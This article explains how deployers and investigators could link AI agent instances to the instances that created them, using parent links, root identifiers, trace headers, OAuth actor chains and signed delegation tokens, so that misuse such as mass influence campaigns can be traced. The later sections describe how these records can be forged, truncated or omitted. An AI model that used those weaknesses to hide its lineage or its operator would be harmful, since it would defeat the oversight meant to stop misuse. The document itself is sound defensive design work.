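# Linking AI instances to the instances that created them, to trace misuse such as mass personalised influence campaigns

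## What ancestor and descendant instances are, and why investigators would link them

Many AI systems can start copies of themselves and give each one a task. Someone who wants to sway an election can use these copies to write to thousands of people at once, under a different name and with a different text for each. Linking AI instances means recording, or later reconstructing, which copy created which, so that an investigator who has one message can find the rest of the campaign and the person behind it.

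*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user instructs one instance of an AI system to carry out a personalised influence campaign. That instance creates many others, each targeting a single person. Chan and colleagues call the first instance the ancestor and the others its descendants. They argue that linking each descendant's ID to the ancestor's could make such misuse easier to investigate and stop.

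An investigator in this case probably starts with one odd message reported by one recipient. The investigator wants to know who started the campaign, because shutting down the instance that wrote the message leaves the others running. The next steps are to find those other instances and the people they contacted, who may need a warning. Links upward lead to the origin, and links downward from there lead to the other instances. The investigator can use these links to identify which instances' logs to request, but the list of people contacted has to come from the logs themselves.

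Similar campaigns exist. The New York Times reported in a story reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) that hundreds of AI agents (systems that operate software on their own) had opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with political posts. These agents ran on models that anyone can download. Other operators use AI through a company that could keep records. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted on its own service between December 2025 and August 2026.

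### Systems, instances and lines of descent

A system is an AI model together with the software that runs it. ChatGPT running GPT-4 is therefore a different system from ChatGPT running another model. A system's deployer is the organisation that runs it for users. The deployer has often developed the model too, and one deployer can build a product on top of another's.

An instance is one running use of a system. Chan and colleagues define it by the user who started it and its own history of interaction, so a chat session is roughly one instance. A single run of an agent is also an instance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares instances to the processes in a computer's operating system. A computer can run the same program five times, and it gives each run its own number.

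It is useful to distinguish a system from its instances because two instances of one system can behave very differently. Their users may have given them different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of them. A statement about the system has to be true regardless of what anyone types into it, so the system's documentation could not record that a user told one instance to pose as a nurse and write to a particular voter. Also, what one instance does has no effect on another unless the two interact or both change something they share, such as a bank account.

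An AI instance is the ancestor of any instance it creates, directly or through other instances, and those instances are its descendants. The root instance is the first in the line, started by a person or organisation. A sub-agent is an instance that another instance creates to do part of its task. Suppose a root instance creates ten sub-agents, one for each region of a country, and each of these creates a hundred more to write to individual voters. The campaign then consists of 1,011 instances, but a voter hears from only one of them, two steps below the root.

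The definition of an instance is hard to apply in some cases. When a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer, Chan and colleagues count the result as a new instance, because there are two histories from that point. When a user reopens a saved chat, they tentatively suggest keeping the old ID, because earlier incidents are still relevant to how the instance will behave. For an agent that runs for months, even an instance may be too coarse a unit, so they allow for identifiers that cover only part of its running time. An investigator can recover the shared history wherever these boundaries are drawn, as long as the new instance's record links to the old one.

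### Branches and merges

If instances only ever created sub-agents, a root instance and its descendants would form a tree, in which every instance except the root has exactly one parent. Copying or combining instances makes this structure more complicated.

In a branch, two instances share an earlier history. This happens when a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, or when one user's session is copied for a second user, who continues from there. Chan and colleagues treat the continuations as separate instances because they can behave independently from then on. The instance that supplied the shared history counts as an ancestor, even if it did nothing to cause the copy.

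In a merge, two instances form a third. Chan and colleagues imagine software that makes the instances of two users debate and returns the outcome to both. The merged instance can draw on what both users typed, while the two original instances keep running. It therefore has two parents, and possibly two roots started by different people. A tree cannot represent this because it allows each instance only one parent. The general form is a directed graph, which has a point for each instance and an arrow from each parent to each of its children. The graph contains no loops, since no instance can create its own ancestor.

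A record format with space for only one parent loses half the origins of every merged instance. Even with complete records, an investigator who traces a message back through its ancestors may arrive at two people, only one of whom knew about the campaign. Branches can mislead in a similar way. If a teacher shared a harmless session on persuasive writing and a stranger used a copy of it to produce propaganda, the teacher's instance would be an ancestor of every message that followed, though the teacher had done nothing wrong. Descent is evidence of where an instance came from, but investigators need other evidence to establish who intended the harm.

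### What an ID contains, and why existing identifiers fall short

Chan and colleagues describe an ID for an AI instance as a container with two parts. The first is an identifier, a unique string that refers to the instance. In their simple version it consists of a code for the system, a colon, and a code for the particular instance. The second part is a set of attributes, which can be any information that bears on the instance:

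- its behaviour, such as incidents in which it was involved
- its properties, such as the results of safety tests on the system
- its context, such as the instructions with which it started
- its relationships to other instances, including those that created it and those it has created

Links to ancestors and descendants are one of several attributes that an instance's ID can provide. The ID can hold an attribute directly or point to a database that holds it, as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. The ID does not have to name the user, because the deployer can keep the record linking the two in its own files.

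Online services already have many ways to identify their users. The campaign of 1,011 instances is a useful case for examining why none of them would be enough.

An account name comes closest. If one user ran the whole campaign from one account with one deployer, the deployer could find all of it by looking up that account. But the deployer would also find the user's innocent sessions, with nothing to separate them from the campaign, and an account shared by a whole company could contain a great many of those. The account name also doesn't help once the user spreads the work over several accounts or deployers.

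An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer to the service. It belongs to a user or a device, so all 1,011 instances could use the same one. Each key also works with only one service. Chan and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that similar tokens, which let a program log in on a user's behalf, cannot be used to link an agent's activity across services or to link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

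An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, may change from one day to the next, and many people can share one. When a deployer runs the instances, the address visible to a website may well be the deployer's, which the campaign shares with thousands of unrelated customers.

A model name is the weakest of the four. Any program can put any name into its requests, so an attacker can copy one. Even an accurate name only narrows the search to everyone who uses that model.

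Chan and colleagues also discuss tools that are less similar to IDs. A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text or images as AI-made, but it contains no information about the instance unless somebody embeds an ID in it. The puzzles that websites use to keep out bots detect a non-human visitor without identifying it. Older identifiers can still help an investigator. In a case about scam phone calls, Chan and colleagues concede that the police could find the caller by tracing IP addresses through internet providers, and that IDs might only save time.

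### Hashes and digital signatures

An ID is only text, so anyone can alter or invent one. Chan and colleagues list three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the recipient, inventing an ID and pretending that a respectable deployer issued it, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance so that suspicion falls on someone uninvolved. The defences against all three use two cryptographic tools that most proposals for linking instances rely on.

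The first tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of some data. A hash function turns an input of any length, from a single word to a whole library, into an output of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing even one character gives an output that looks unrelated. With a secure hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share an output.

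Suppose a deployer stores the record "instance A created instance B" and gives its hash to an outside party. If anyone later changes B to C, the hash of the altered record will no longer match the one the outside party holds. The outside party doesn't need to see the record itself unless there is a dispute. But if the hash is kept only with the record, it gives no protection, because a forger can change the record and compute a new hash.

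A digital signature closes that gap. The signer first generates two matching keys, which are in practice very large numbers. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes the public key. To sign a record, the signer's software usually computes the record's hash and combines it with the secret key to produce a signature:

signature = Sign(secret key, hash of record)

Anyone who has the record, the signature and the public key can then run a check:

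Verify(public key, hash of record, signature) = true or false

The check fails if the record has changed by even one character or was signed with a different secret key. The signer can safely publish the public key because it can't be used to sign records, only to check signatures. But whoever checks a signature still needs to know whose public key it is. On the web, certificate authorities check who controls a site and vouch for its key. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could do the same for those who issue IDs.

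A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key signed a particular text. It does not prove that the text is true, because a careless deployer can sign a wrong record. Anyone who steals the key can also produce signatures that pass the check. Signing an ID does not by itself prevent the third attack, because a signed ID is still valid when somebody copies it onto another instance. To prevent that, the ID has to be bound to the particular output that the instance produced.

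### How far such campaigns move opinion

How much of this machinery is worth building depends partly on how much harm the campaigns do. The best field evidence on covert persuasion by chatbots comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered an opening over the next eight weeks. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

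Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the effect on this measure might be zero. There was a small but detectable shift on a finer scale built from three questions. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points.

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added features to the service to steer conversations towards economics. But rarity cannot fully explain the result, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, and their views shifted no more. Velez and colleagues suspect that a passing remark in a chat about something else is much less persuasive than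 a sustained argument.

When people do argue with an AI, the persuasive effects are large. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found across 18,978 conversations that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters.

A campaign of descendant instances falls somewhere between the two conditions that Velez and colleagues compared. Each instance can raise its chosen subject at once, which the covert chatbot could not. But it is writing to strangers, who can ignore it, whereas the researchers paid their participants to take part. If everyone who replies has a full conversation, and each conversation has the 21-point effect, a 5% reply rate would produce an average shift of roughly 1 point among everyone contacted. At a 1% reply rate, a campaign that wrote to a million people would change about 2,100 minds.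 Even that estimate is probably too high, since people are suspicious of an unknown account that starts an argument about politics. The evidence therefore suggests modest effects per person contacted, though Velez and colleagues note that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did not find that customised messages persuaded people much better than a single generic one. Operators may still want to tailor messages because a thousand different texts are harder to recognise as one campaign than a thousand copies of the same text.

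None of these experiments tested a whole campaign, with many instances writing to strangers under false names and perhaps backing one another up. They also measured attitudes, which may be the wrong target. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, interviewed two Clemson University researchers who had followed fabricated Russian stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Operations like that one mostly try to change what people talk about, and a survey on basic income would not detect that. The gravest cases on record also don't depend on winning over strangers one at a time. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the first two campaigns that OpenAI has rated as high-impact, at 4 and 5 on a scale of 6, used invented journalists to plant propaganda in real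 news outlets.

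## How a deployer can record which instance created which

Linking is easiest when one deployer runs every instance in a campaign. The deployer's software starts each instance, so it can record in the deployer's own database which existing instance requested the new one. The deployer doesn't need the signatures that matter once several companies rely on each other's records.

The program that launches instances should record each new instance's parent. The model can't be relied on to do this, because an operator can instruct it to leave things out and an attacker who hijacks an instance can make it name a false parent. The launching program should also save the record before the new instance does any work. According to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*, a guide to logging for agents built on the company's Claude Code software, Claude Code sends its traces and logs every five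 seconds by default. Any data not yet sent is lost if the process is killed, and an agent can start many sub-agents in five seconds.

Each instance needs an identifier before anything can link to it. Chan and colleagues propose this form:

`system_identifier:instance_identifier`

When the deployer changes the underlying model, the part before the colon should change. Chan and colleagues add that the deployer could append the exact time of creation. This would help reveal a campaign, since a thousand instances started within a few minutes are conspicuous.

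### The events that create an instance

Chan and colleagues suggest a rule for each of five events at which a deployer could assign an identifier or record a link.

| Event | Identifier | Link |
|---|---|---|
| A user starts a new chat | New | None, because this is a root instance |
| A user reopens a saved session | The old one, tentatively | Needed only if the deployer assigns a new identifier |
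| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate one for each branch | From each branch to the shared ancestor |
| Software combines several instances into a composite | New | From the composite to every instance in it |
| A customer fine-tunes a system | New system identifier | From the new system to the original one |

The deployer can apply the rule for composites only if it runs the software that does the combining, so it will miss composites formed on a user's own machine.

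Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a customer's own data. It produces a new system, so the link joins two system identifiers. If an operator has fine-tuned a model on propaganda and nobody else has access to it, a search for its system identifier returns every instance that ran on that model. Chan and colleagues are more hesitant about recording the training data, because some deployers look at it only to detect abuse and comply with the law.

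An instance starting a sub-agent is the event that matters most here, but it is not among the five. Chan and colleagues clearly have it in mind, since in their example of scam phone calls the police find the caller through links between parent and child agents. The natural rule is to give each sub-agent a new identifier with a parent link to the instance that requested it.

Recording the type of event along with the link would also help. "Created by", "copied from" and "combined from" all make one instance the ancestor of another, but only "created by" suggests that the ancestor gave the new instance its instructions. In the case of the teacher whose session a stranger copied, an investigator who saw a "copied from" link would know straight away that the teacher's instance had not started the propaganda.

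### Parent links and root identifiers

A deployer can store an instance's descent as a parent link, which identifies only the instance one step up. The deployer can also store a root identifier, copying it from the root instance into the record of every descendant.

Parent links preserve the structure of the campaign, so an investigator can see that a group of writers had the same manager and therefore probably had similar instructions. But to find the whole campaign, the investigator has to follow the links one at a time, and a missing link cuts off every instance below it. With root identifiers, one search returns every instance in the campaign, and a missing identifier hides only the instance it belonged to. However, the search returns an unsorted list that doesn't distinguish managers from writers.

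Root identifiers need care at branches and merges. If the stranger's copy keeps the root identifier of the teacher's session, a search for the rest of the propaganda also returns everything the teacher's instance went on to create. The deployer can prevent this by issuing a new root identifier whenever a session passes to a new user, with a "copied from" link to the old session. A composite must carry the root identifiers of all its parents.

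The deployer also has to decide how much one root identifier should cover. A company's assistant that runs for a year may start a hundred thousand sub-agents, and an identifier shared by all of them is little more useful for tracing than an account name. A separate identifier for each task, or for each user instruction, would distinguish an influence campaign from the rest of the assistant's work.

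### A campaign of 1,021 instances

Suppose a root instance creates 20 managers, one for each region of a country, and each manager creates 50 writers that each contact one voter. The campaign then has 1 + 20 + 1,000 = 1,021 instances. A voter in the thirteenth region reports a message, and the investigator establishes that writer 637 produced it. The deployer's database contains these records, among others:

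| Instance | Identifier | Parent link | Root identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | acme-7:r | none | acme-7:r |
| Manager 13 | acme-7:m13 | acme-7:r | acme-7:r |
| Writer 637 | acme-7:w637 | acme-7:m13 | acme-7:r |

In a real system, the part after the colon would be a long random string. To trace writer 637 to a user's account, the investigator looks up the writer and finds manager 13 in its parent link, then looks up manager 13 and finds the root. The root has no parent, and the deployer's files connect it to the account.

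To walk down from the root, the investigator searches for every record that has the root as its parent, which returns the 20 managers, and then searches once for each manager to find its 50 writers. Finding all 1,020 descendants this way takes 21 searches, while a single search for the root identifier returns the whole campaign.

Some records will be missing, perhaps because a process crashed or somebody deleted a file. Suppose each parent link survives with probability 0.9, independently of the others. To reach a writer from the root, the investigator needs both the writer's link and its manager's link. Both survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the investigator can expect to reach about 810 of the 1,000 writers. If each writer carries the root identifier instead, and each copy survives with probability 0.9, the investigator can expect to reach about 900.

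Parent links also make the number of writers within reach much less predictable, because losing one manager link cuts off 50 writers at once. All 20 manager links have only a 12% chance of surviving. The number of writers within reach has a standard deviation of about 61 with parent links, compared with 9.5 with root identifiers. Extra layers widen the gap in the share of instances reached. Five steps below the root, parent links would reach only 59% of the instances (0.9 to the fifth power), while root identifiers would still reach 90%.

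A deployer can do better by storing more than one of these. Chan and colleagues suggest that an instance's ID include its descendants as well as its ancestors, so each link is stored in both the child's record and the parent's and is lost only if both copies are. A deployer can also store a root identifier and a parent link for every instance. If a writer's root identifier is lost, its parent link still identifies its manager, and the records of the other writers under that manager almost certainly show which campaign it belonged to.

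| What the deployer stores | Chance of reaching a given writer | Expected number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent link in the child's record | 0.9 × 0.9 | 810 |
| Root identifier | 0.9 | 900 |
| Parent link in both records | 0.99 × 0.99 | 980 |
| Root identifier and parent link | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 | 990 |

These figures depend on the losses being independent. If the deployer loses whole records, a writer's parent link and root identifier are lost together, and the expected number is again about 900 even when the deployer stores both.

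An investigator who starts from writer 637 also has to trace the links up to the root before coming down. With parent links alone, the investigator reaches the root 81% of the time. In another 9% of cases the trail stops at manager 13, and the investigator finds only about 44 of that manager's other writers. In the remaining 10% the trail ends at writer 637. With root identifiers, the investigator finds about 900 writers 90% of the time and only writer 637 the other 10%.

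### How software tracing already does both

Software engineers have a similar problem. One click in an online shop can set off requests to dozens of programs, and when something fails, the engineers need to know which request led to which. Tracing tools record this. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a short header that programs attach to the requests they send one another. The standard includes this example:

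`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first 00 is a version number. The long string after it is the trace-id, which stays the same from the original click to the last request, so it works like a root identifier. The shorter string is the parent-id, which works like a parent link. Each program that takes part in the trace replaces the parent-id with the ID of its own current operation before sending a request onwards. The final 01 means that the sender may have recorded its step. If a deployer used this header in the example campaign, all 1,020 requests to start an instance would carry the same trace-id, and each manager's 50 requests would carry parent-ids from that manager's own steps.

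When a request arrives without the header, or with one the receiving program can't read, the program generates a new trace-id and starts a new trace. An instance that has lost its header therefore looks like a root instance. An investigator who reaches an apparent root should check whether a person started it.

The header is easy to fake. W3C warns that an attacker could forge matching trace-ids until the monitoring data become useless. The standard also forbids personal information in the header, so the deployer has to get the user's name from its own files.

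Trace Context tracks individual requests, and one instance can make hundreds of them. Tools can group these requests by agent using *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of standard names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source tracing project. The conventions define one type of span, or recorded step, for creating an agent and another for each time a program invokes it, with fields for the agent's ID and the conversation's ID. The agent ID can refer to a product that runs thousands of times, such as a maths tutor, so the conversation ID is closer to an identifier for an instance. In mid-2026, AAIF, a foundation for open agent software, still described the conventions as experimental but noted that the major tracing products could already read them.

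### What agent products log when they start sub-agents

Agents that run on OpenAI's agent service produce traces by default. OpenAI's *Tracing* contains a recorded session in which a root agent starts two sub-agents, one to run a command and one to fetch documents. The trace labels each agent as root or sub-agent. It lists the two calls that started the sub-agents among the root's steps, and it shows the sub-agents beneath the root with their own model responses and tool calls. An investigator could see in a minute which agent started which.

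Each of these traces covers one turn, which is the work that follows a message from the user. If an operator steers a campaign with new messages over several weeks, its steps will be spread across many traces, and the investigator will need the session ID to link them.

Anthropic's monitoring guide for Claude Code describes both ways of recording descent. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's steps appear in the trace beneath the parent's tool call, which amounts to a parent link. If the agents belong to a scripted workflow, the events for their model requests and tool calls also carry a run identifier, as do those of any agents they start in turn. Searching for this identifier returns the whole run, much as searching for a root identifier would.

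Claude Code also passes the trace header to the commands it runs. If an agent uses a command to launch a second copy of Claude Code, that copy can join the same trace. A copy opened for interactive use ignores the header, because it might otherwise pick up a stray value from its environment and join the wrong trace. Ignoring the header prevents these false links but also loses some genuine ones.

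By default, OpenAI's dashboard shows the recorded inputs and outputs of each step, while Claude Code's tracing is off until the customer turns it on. Even then, it leaves out prompt text unless the customer asks for it, and it sends the data to a collector the customer chooses. Someone running a covert campaign has no reason to turn it on. Anthropic keeps separate operational logs, which an investigator would have to request from the company.

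According to Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file*, Claude Code saves a log for each sub-agent on the user's disk, along with a companion file of a few hundred bytes. The companion file contains the sub-agent's type, the parent's description of the task, and the ID of the tool call that started the sub-agent. The rest of the relationship between parent and sub-agent has to be worked out from the folder that holds the files, so anyone who copied the log without its folder and companion file would lose the link.

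Smaller projects have reached the same design. *Span Schema*, which documents a tracing plugin for the open-source agent OpenClaw, lists one field for a trace ID that parent and child sessions share and another for the parent step's ID.

### Who acted on whose behalf

A trace shows which step led to which, but an investigator also wants to know who authorised the work. TinyFish criticises OpenTelemetry's fields on this point in a company newsletter. The fields identify the version of the software that ran, which a developer needs to fix a fault, but an auditor would want to know who gave the agent permission to act and within what limits.

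The World Wide Web Consortium has a separate vocabulary for such questions, called PROV, which it published in 2013. Its term *actedOnBehalfOf* connects an agent to another agent that gave it authority and keeps some responsibility for the result. In PROV an agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. The chain above writer 637 would look like this:

- writer 637 *actedOnBehalfOf* manager 13
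- manager 13 *actedOnBehalfOf* the root instance
- the root instance *actedOnBehalfOf* the user

PROV uses a different term, *wasDerivedFrom*, for things made from earlier things. This resolves the case of the copied session. The history in the stranger's session *wasDerivedFrom* the teacher's, but the stranger's instance acted only on behalf of the stranger. An investigator who followed the *actedOnBehalfOf* statements would therefore not reach the teacher.

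Many companies' access controls discard this chain. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a person who delegates to a planner agent, which delegates to an executor agent, which uses a tool that calls another agent. The programs that decide whether to allow a request typically keep only the most recent caller's identity. Their logs would show writer 637 as the sender of a message, but not who or what delegated the work to it. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes fixing this with a tree of records, modelled on ordinary software tracing, that keeps responsibility attached to the right agent as work passes from one to the next.

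### What a fuller record holds and what it costs

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, set out the information that describes a single use of a tool. It includes the ordered chain of people and agents behind the request, the operation and its target, the permission that the chain passed down, and evidence of where the content came from. For writer 637, a record along these lines might contain:

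- the planners, which are the root instance and manager 13, and the user behind them
- the executor, writer 637
- the tool, a messaging service, with the recipient and the text of the message
- the authority, such as permission to send from one account until the end of the month
- the prompt that manager 13 passed down

An instance should never have more authority than the one that created it. Tallam defines what an agent may do as the unexpired permissions it shares with everyone above it in the chain. Suppose the root instance may read a list of voters and send messages, but passes on only the permission to send. If writer 637 nevertheless had a voter's age and street, and the deployer enforced its permissions, that information probably reached it in a prompt from an instance above it, and an investigator can look there for its source.

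The prompt is probably the most valuable item to record, because an instruction to pose as a nurse and discourage people from voting is evidence of intent. But the sub-agent may have received more than the parent's message. Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may have hidden prompts, separate memories and their own credentials. A deployer that wants a complete account has to save the full text each sub-agent started with.

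It also helps if a missing record can be detected. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a single-author draft internet standard, has each of an agent's records include the hash of the previous one. If someone deletes a record, the next one contains a hash that matches nothing, and Hood would treat this as evidence of forgery or omission. The chain links only one agent's records. To connect several agents, the draft has an optional task identifier that is sent with every request in a shared task. That version of the draft expired on 27 November 2026.

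The links take up very little storage. At 300 bytes each, roughly the size of the companion files that Pearce describes, the 1,020 links in the example would take up 0.3 megabytes. A deployer that started a billion instances a day would add 300 gigabytes of links a day, and the total would depend on how long it kept them.

Text takes up far more room. Claude Code cuts off each piece of logged content at 60 kilobytes by default. If all 1,020 prompts were that long, they would fill about 61 megabytes, or 200 times as much as the links. Logs of complete requests grow faster still, because each request to the model repeats the whole conversation so far. If a conversation has *n* exchanges and each adds *s* bytes, the logged requests add up to

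*s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

bytes. Twenty exchanges of 2 kilobytes each contain only 40 kilobytes of text, but the log would take up 420.

A deployer can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and putting only its hash in the records that use it. The 50 writers under manager 13 probably received the same instructions with a different voter's details filled in. If the deployer saves those details separately, it needs only one copy of the shared instructions for all 50 writers.

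Engineers often cut costs by recording only a sample of events. W3C gives the example of keeping one trace in 100, chosen at random. That may be enough to find a slow program, but a campaign that formed a single trace would have a 99% chance of leaving no record. If each program made its own random choice, only fragments of a trace would remain. A deployer can still sample the ordinary steps as long as it keeps every event that creates an instance, since these are a small share of the total. In OpenAI's example session, only 2 of the 21 model responses and tool calls started a sub-agent.

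## How the link is carried and proved when several companies are involved

A deployer's database is enough only while every instance runs on that deployer's own service. Suppose the root instance and its 20 managers run at one company, Acme, but each manager gets its 50 writers from a second company, Birch. When manager 13 asks for a writer, Acme logs an outgoing request and Birch logs an incoming request from a customer. Neither company can see the other's logs. If an investigator asks Birch about writer 637, Birch will find no recorded parent, so the writer will look like a root, as will the other 999.

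Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, sets out this problem for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. No single organisation sees the whole chain, so their records have to fit together afterwards. The two companies may never have dealt with each other. Reece also argues that Birch should not have to call Acme every time an agent acts. Such calls would slow the agent down, fail whenever Acme was offline, and reveal to Acme where its customers' agents were working. The link therefore has to travel with the request, in a form that Birch can check on its own.

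Manager 13 could easily pass an identifier to another company in the trace header that software engineers already use. But anyone can fake that header, and a false link between companies can put suspicion on someone uninvolved. Most of the proposals below differ in who has to sign the link, and therefore in who can forge it.

### Nested actors in an access token

OAuth is the standard that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. An ordinary token identifies the user, the program that asked for it, what the program may do and when the permission ends. If the 1,000 writers are all runs of one program, their tokens can all carry the same program identifier, with nothing to distinguish writer 637 from writer 638 or to identify the manager that asked for either of them.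 A token for another service comes from another issuer and may have no field in common with the first. Chan and colleagues therefore concluded that such tokens cannot link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), a standard also known as RFC 8693, defines a way to keep more of the history. A program that has received a token sends it to an authorisation server and gets back a new token for the next service. If the program sends only the user's token, the new one identifies only the user, and the next service can't tell that anyone else is involved. This is called impersonation. If the program also sends a token that identifies the program, the server can issue one that identifies both the user and the program. This is called delegation, and the new token records the program in a field called `act`, short for actor.

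Each exchange can wrap the previous actor inside the new one. After three hops, the part of writer 637's token that records its descent could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": {
    "sub": "birch-2:w637",
    "act": {
      "sub": "acme-7:m13",
      "act": { "sub": "acme-7:r" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the user. The outermost `act` is the current actor, writer 637, and each `act` nested inside it is an earlier actor, so the root instance comes last. An investigator with this token could read the whole line of descent from it.

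However, the standard gives little reason to record the inner levels correctly. A service that receives the token must base its decision only on the user and the current actor, and Jones describes the earlier actors as informational only. A wrong entry for manager 13 would therefore cause no noticeable error. The authorisation server also decides whether a token includes an `act` field. The manager and the root instance sign nothing, so anyone relying on the history has to trust the server that recorded it.

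The standard doesn't require the entries to identify instances either. In its example of a nested chain, the actors are whole services, each identified by a web address. If Birch did the same, all 1,000 writers would have identical entries. The exchange also doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one, so if Acme cancels manager 13's token, the token that writer 637 obtained with it may keep working. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) adds that existing specifications don't represent the `act` field consistently across the kinds of token that contain it.

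*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to close several of these gaps. A server creates a chain identifier when the work starts, and every later exchange has to preserve it, including exchanges at another company's server, so it works like a root identifier. In the stricter versions, each actor also signs a proof of its own step. The token then carries a running commitment, which contains the hash of the newest proof and the hash of the previous commitment, so nobody can change an earlier step without breaking the later ones. But a hash alone doesn't reveal what an actor signed, so somebody has to keep the proofs.

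Deployers using this scheme can show the next company the whole chain, selected parts of it, or only the current actor. If they show only the current actor, a service that received writer 637's token would learn nothing about manager 13, and an investigator would have to rely on the records of the servers that issued the tokens.

Each token also covers only one path. Prasad and colleagues leave out any method for finding siblings, the other instances with the same parent. An investigator can follow writer 637's token up to the root, but to find the other 999 writers, the investigator would have to ask each deployer to search its records for the same chain identifier.

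### A signed chain that travels with the task

Human Delegation Provenance puts the whole history into one token that grows as the task proceeds. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes version 0.1 of the protocol, which works in three steps.

When a person authorises a task, software acting for that person (the issuer in the protocol) creates the token. The token contains an ID, the time of issue, an expiry time and a session ID. It also contains an identifier for the person, a statement of what the person asked for, and optionally a limit on the number of hops. At this point the chain of hops is empty. The issuer signs all of this to produce the root signature.

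Each agent that handles the task then adds a hop. The hop contains a sequence number, the agent's identifier, the time, a summary of what the agent is doing, and the number of the hop it came from. Each hop gets its own signature, which covers everything before it:

hop signature *n* = Sign(key, [root signature, hop 1, …, hop *n* − 1, new hop])

This calculation includes the earlier hops and their signatures. In the example campaign, hop 1 would be the root instance, hop 2 manager 13 and hop 3 writer 637. If someone later changed "manager 13" to "manager 12" in hop 2, the signatures on hops 2 and 3 would both fail.

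Anyone who receives the token runs seven checks in order and rejects it at the first failure:

1. The token uses a supported version of the protocol.
2. It has not expired.
3. The root signature matches the issuer's public key.
4. The hop numbers have no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop signature matches the hop and everything before it.
6. The number of hops is within the limit.
7. The session ID matches the current session.

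The checks need only the issuer's public key, the session ID and the time, so a company can run them without contacting anyone. According to Dalugoda, a typical ten-hop token is 4 to 8 kilobytes and takes under 2 milliseconds to check.

For an investigator, the main weakness of version 0.1 is that every signature, including those on the hops, is made with the issuer's key. The signature on hop 3 therefore shows only that the issuer recorded writer 637's involvement, not that writer 637 or Birch had any part in it. If Acme is the issuer, it can add a hop for any agent at any company, and the token will pass all seven checks. Birch could also deny a genuine hop, since its own signature appears nowhere. If Acme shared its key so that Birch could sign hops directly, Birch could also forge the hops of Acme's agents. Dalugoda plans to give each agent its own key in version 0.2.

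Someone can also shorten the chain by removing hops from the end. Each hop signature covers only what came before it, so a token that has lost its last hop still passes the checks. If a dishonest party removed hop 3, the chain would appear to end at manager 13. The checks also cannot detect a false summary. If manager 13 falsely described its task as a customer survey, the protocol would preserve that description.

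The original checks work better for a service deciding whether to accept a request than for an investigation. Tokens expire after 24 hours by default, so an investigator who arrived a week later would have to reject the token at the second check. The October 2026 revision of *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) resolves this by dropping the expiry and session checks and redefining the token as a record for examining events afterwards. Hops added after the expiry time stay in the record, and an auditor reports them as late. The issuer's key still signs every hop.

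The revised token keeps the human's request next to each agent's own account of the task, so an auditor can also see roughly where the work departed from the request. If the user asked for a survey and the word "voters" first appears in manager 13's hop, the auditor knows to examine that instance.

But the revision forbids a service from refusing a request because the token is missing or invalid. This rule is sensible, because a second system of access control can be attacked separately from the first, but it also means that a campaign's operator loses nothing by leaving the token out.

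### Signatures and records from each participant

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each agent signs its own delegations. The token begins with a block signed by the person's system, which sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the number of further delegations allowed, normally three. An agent that passes on work appends a block with its own signature. This block records the identities of both agents and the purpose of the delegation, and it can narrow but not widen the permissions. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a block with a hash of the result. Under this protocol, manager 13 would sign the statement that it had passed work to writer 637, so the link would no longer depend on the issuer's word.

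Long-lived agents can have an identity at a company's web domain, where anyone can look up the public key. That would be impractical for a thousand writer sub-agents that each exist for a few minutes, so the parent generates a new pair of keys for each one and the public key itself becomes the sub-agent's identifier. This requires no registration, but only the block that the parent signed connects the identifier to anyone, so somebody has to keep that block after the token expires. Because the parent could have kept a copy of the secret key, a signature made with it doesn't prove that the sub-agent, rather than the parent, signed.

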